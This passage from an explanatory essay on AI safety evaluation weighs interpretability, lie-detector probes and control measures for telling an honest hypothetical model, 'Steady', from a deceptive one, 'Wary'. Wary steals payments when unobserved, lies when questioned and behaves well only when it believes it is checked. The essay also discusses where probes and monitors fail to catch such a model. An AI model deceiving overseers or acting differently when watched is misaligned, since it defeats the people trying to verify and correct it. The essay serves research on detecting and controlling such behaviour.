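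Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what happens inside a model to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain many messy special cases alongside their more orderly parts. A capable model might learn to organise its computations in a way that particular tools can't read. Nanda doubts that any current method, internal or behavioural, will provide highly reliable safeguards (something like a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe) for AI systems far more capable than people.

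He was especially doubtful about proving that something isn't there. Finding a mechanism for theft in Wary would be strong evidence against it, but failing to find one in Steady might only mean that the inspector had missed it. Nanda asked how much of a model someone would need to understand to rule out deception, and whether 99 percent or 99.99 percent would be enough. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where a deceptive mechanism might be hiding. Another reader agreed in principle but said that existing explanations covered at most about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers were trying to explain.

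Some of the experiments that seem to require internals also have easier substitutes. A tester could edit Wary's chain of thought so that Wary appears to have decided it is not being tested. She could also question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, since the copies can't coordinate their answers. These methods have weaknesses too, because a model might not believe an inserted conclusion. But they weaken the argument that a company can learn nothing without reading activations.

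Nanda therefore recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. A probe that takes little compute could check everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to a test that takes more, such as another AI model that reads the chain of thought. Even a mediocre tool is useful if it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose an interview misses 50 out of 100 models like Wary, and a probe misses 40. About 20 of the 100 will get past both if the mistakes are unrelated, but as many as 40 will if the same models tend to fool both.

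Other researchers had been lowering their expectations too. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical commentary, notes that researchers at Google DeepMind announced that March that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast and summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". The interview records Nanda as a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. By December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to understand models completely, and he wanted projects that researchers could check on current models and connect to a definite safety goal.

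Supporters and critics of the ambitious programme may disagree more about what to hope for than about what to do next. A company choosing between Steady and Wary today would use whatever tools worked, and nobody in the debate thinks it should ignore the internals.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful auditing tool among several, even if it partly responds to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as "there is at least a 95 percent chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". A developer could make such a claim an essential part of its argument that a model is safe to release.

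The two hopes require very different levels of accuracy. Suppose the company has mixed up its models, and the one the inspector is testing is equally likely to be Steady or Wary. She asks whether it would steal if nobody were watching. It says no, which is a lie if it is Wary and Wary knows what it would do. She then applies a probe to the answer.

The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on models trained to deceive. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, it must catch 31 percent of the lies. The FAR.AI probe caught 94 percent of false denials of a hidden goal and wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest ones. Starting from even odds, these rates would give:

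| Probe | Chance that the model is Wary after a flag | Chance that the model is Wary after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" | 97% | 41% |
| FAR.AI | 97% | 6% |

A flag from either probe is equally strong evidence of a lie, because each is about 31 times as likely to flag a lie as an honest answer. Under the weak hope, both are therefore worth using, at least when there is already a serious suspicion.

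The passes are much less alike. After a pass from the "did you lie?" probe, the inspector would know little more than before. A pass from the FAR.AI probe would leave a 6 percent chance that she had Wary, just above the 5 percent that the 95 percent standard allows. But the 6 percent figure holds only if the probe works as well on Wary as on the models researchers tested it on. If it caught 60 percent of Wary's lies instead of 94, the chance after a pass would be 29 percent.

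Cooney and colleagues concluded that the strong hope was well out of reach for the methods they tested, while the weak hope remained plausible. To make the strong claim, a developer would have to estimate how often its detector misses a lie and justify applying that estimate to a model it had never caught lying. The researchers suggested contests in which one team builds models that lie and another tries to catch them, but they weren't sure that even many rounds would produce a fully satisfactory argument.

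### Preventing the harm, whatever the motive

Cooney and colleagues also give an argument for settling for the weak hope. People fundamentally want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. The company doesn't need to know Wary's motives if Wary can't steal. It could require a second approval for every new bank account, limit how much the model can pay in a day, and have someone compare payments with deliveries. These measures would also catch honest mistakes by Steady, which no lie detector would find.

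Researchers in the field of AI control take this approach. According to a commenter on Nanda's essay, they usually assume that a model's internals and its answers can't be trusted, and rely on showing that the model can't do certain things. Wary is an unusually good candidate for control because it behaves well whenever it thinks someone is checking. If the company did check every payment, and Wary knew it, Wary would behave as well as Steady.

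The company would have to keep checking for as long as it used the model, and the checks would have to be good enough to recognise a theft. A theft is easy to recognise in an invoice for office chairs. But if the company later asked the model to design a tax structure that none of its staff could follow, they might watch every step and still not know whether the model was stealing. The company could then refuse to use the model for the work or go back to trying to judge the model's motives.
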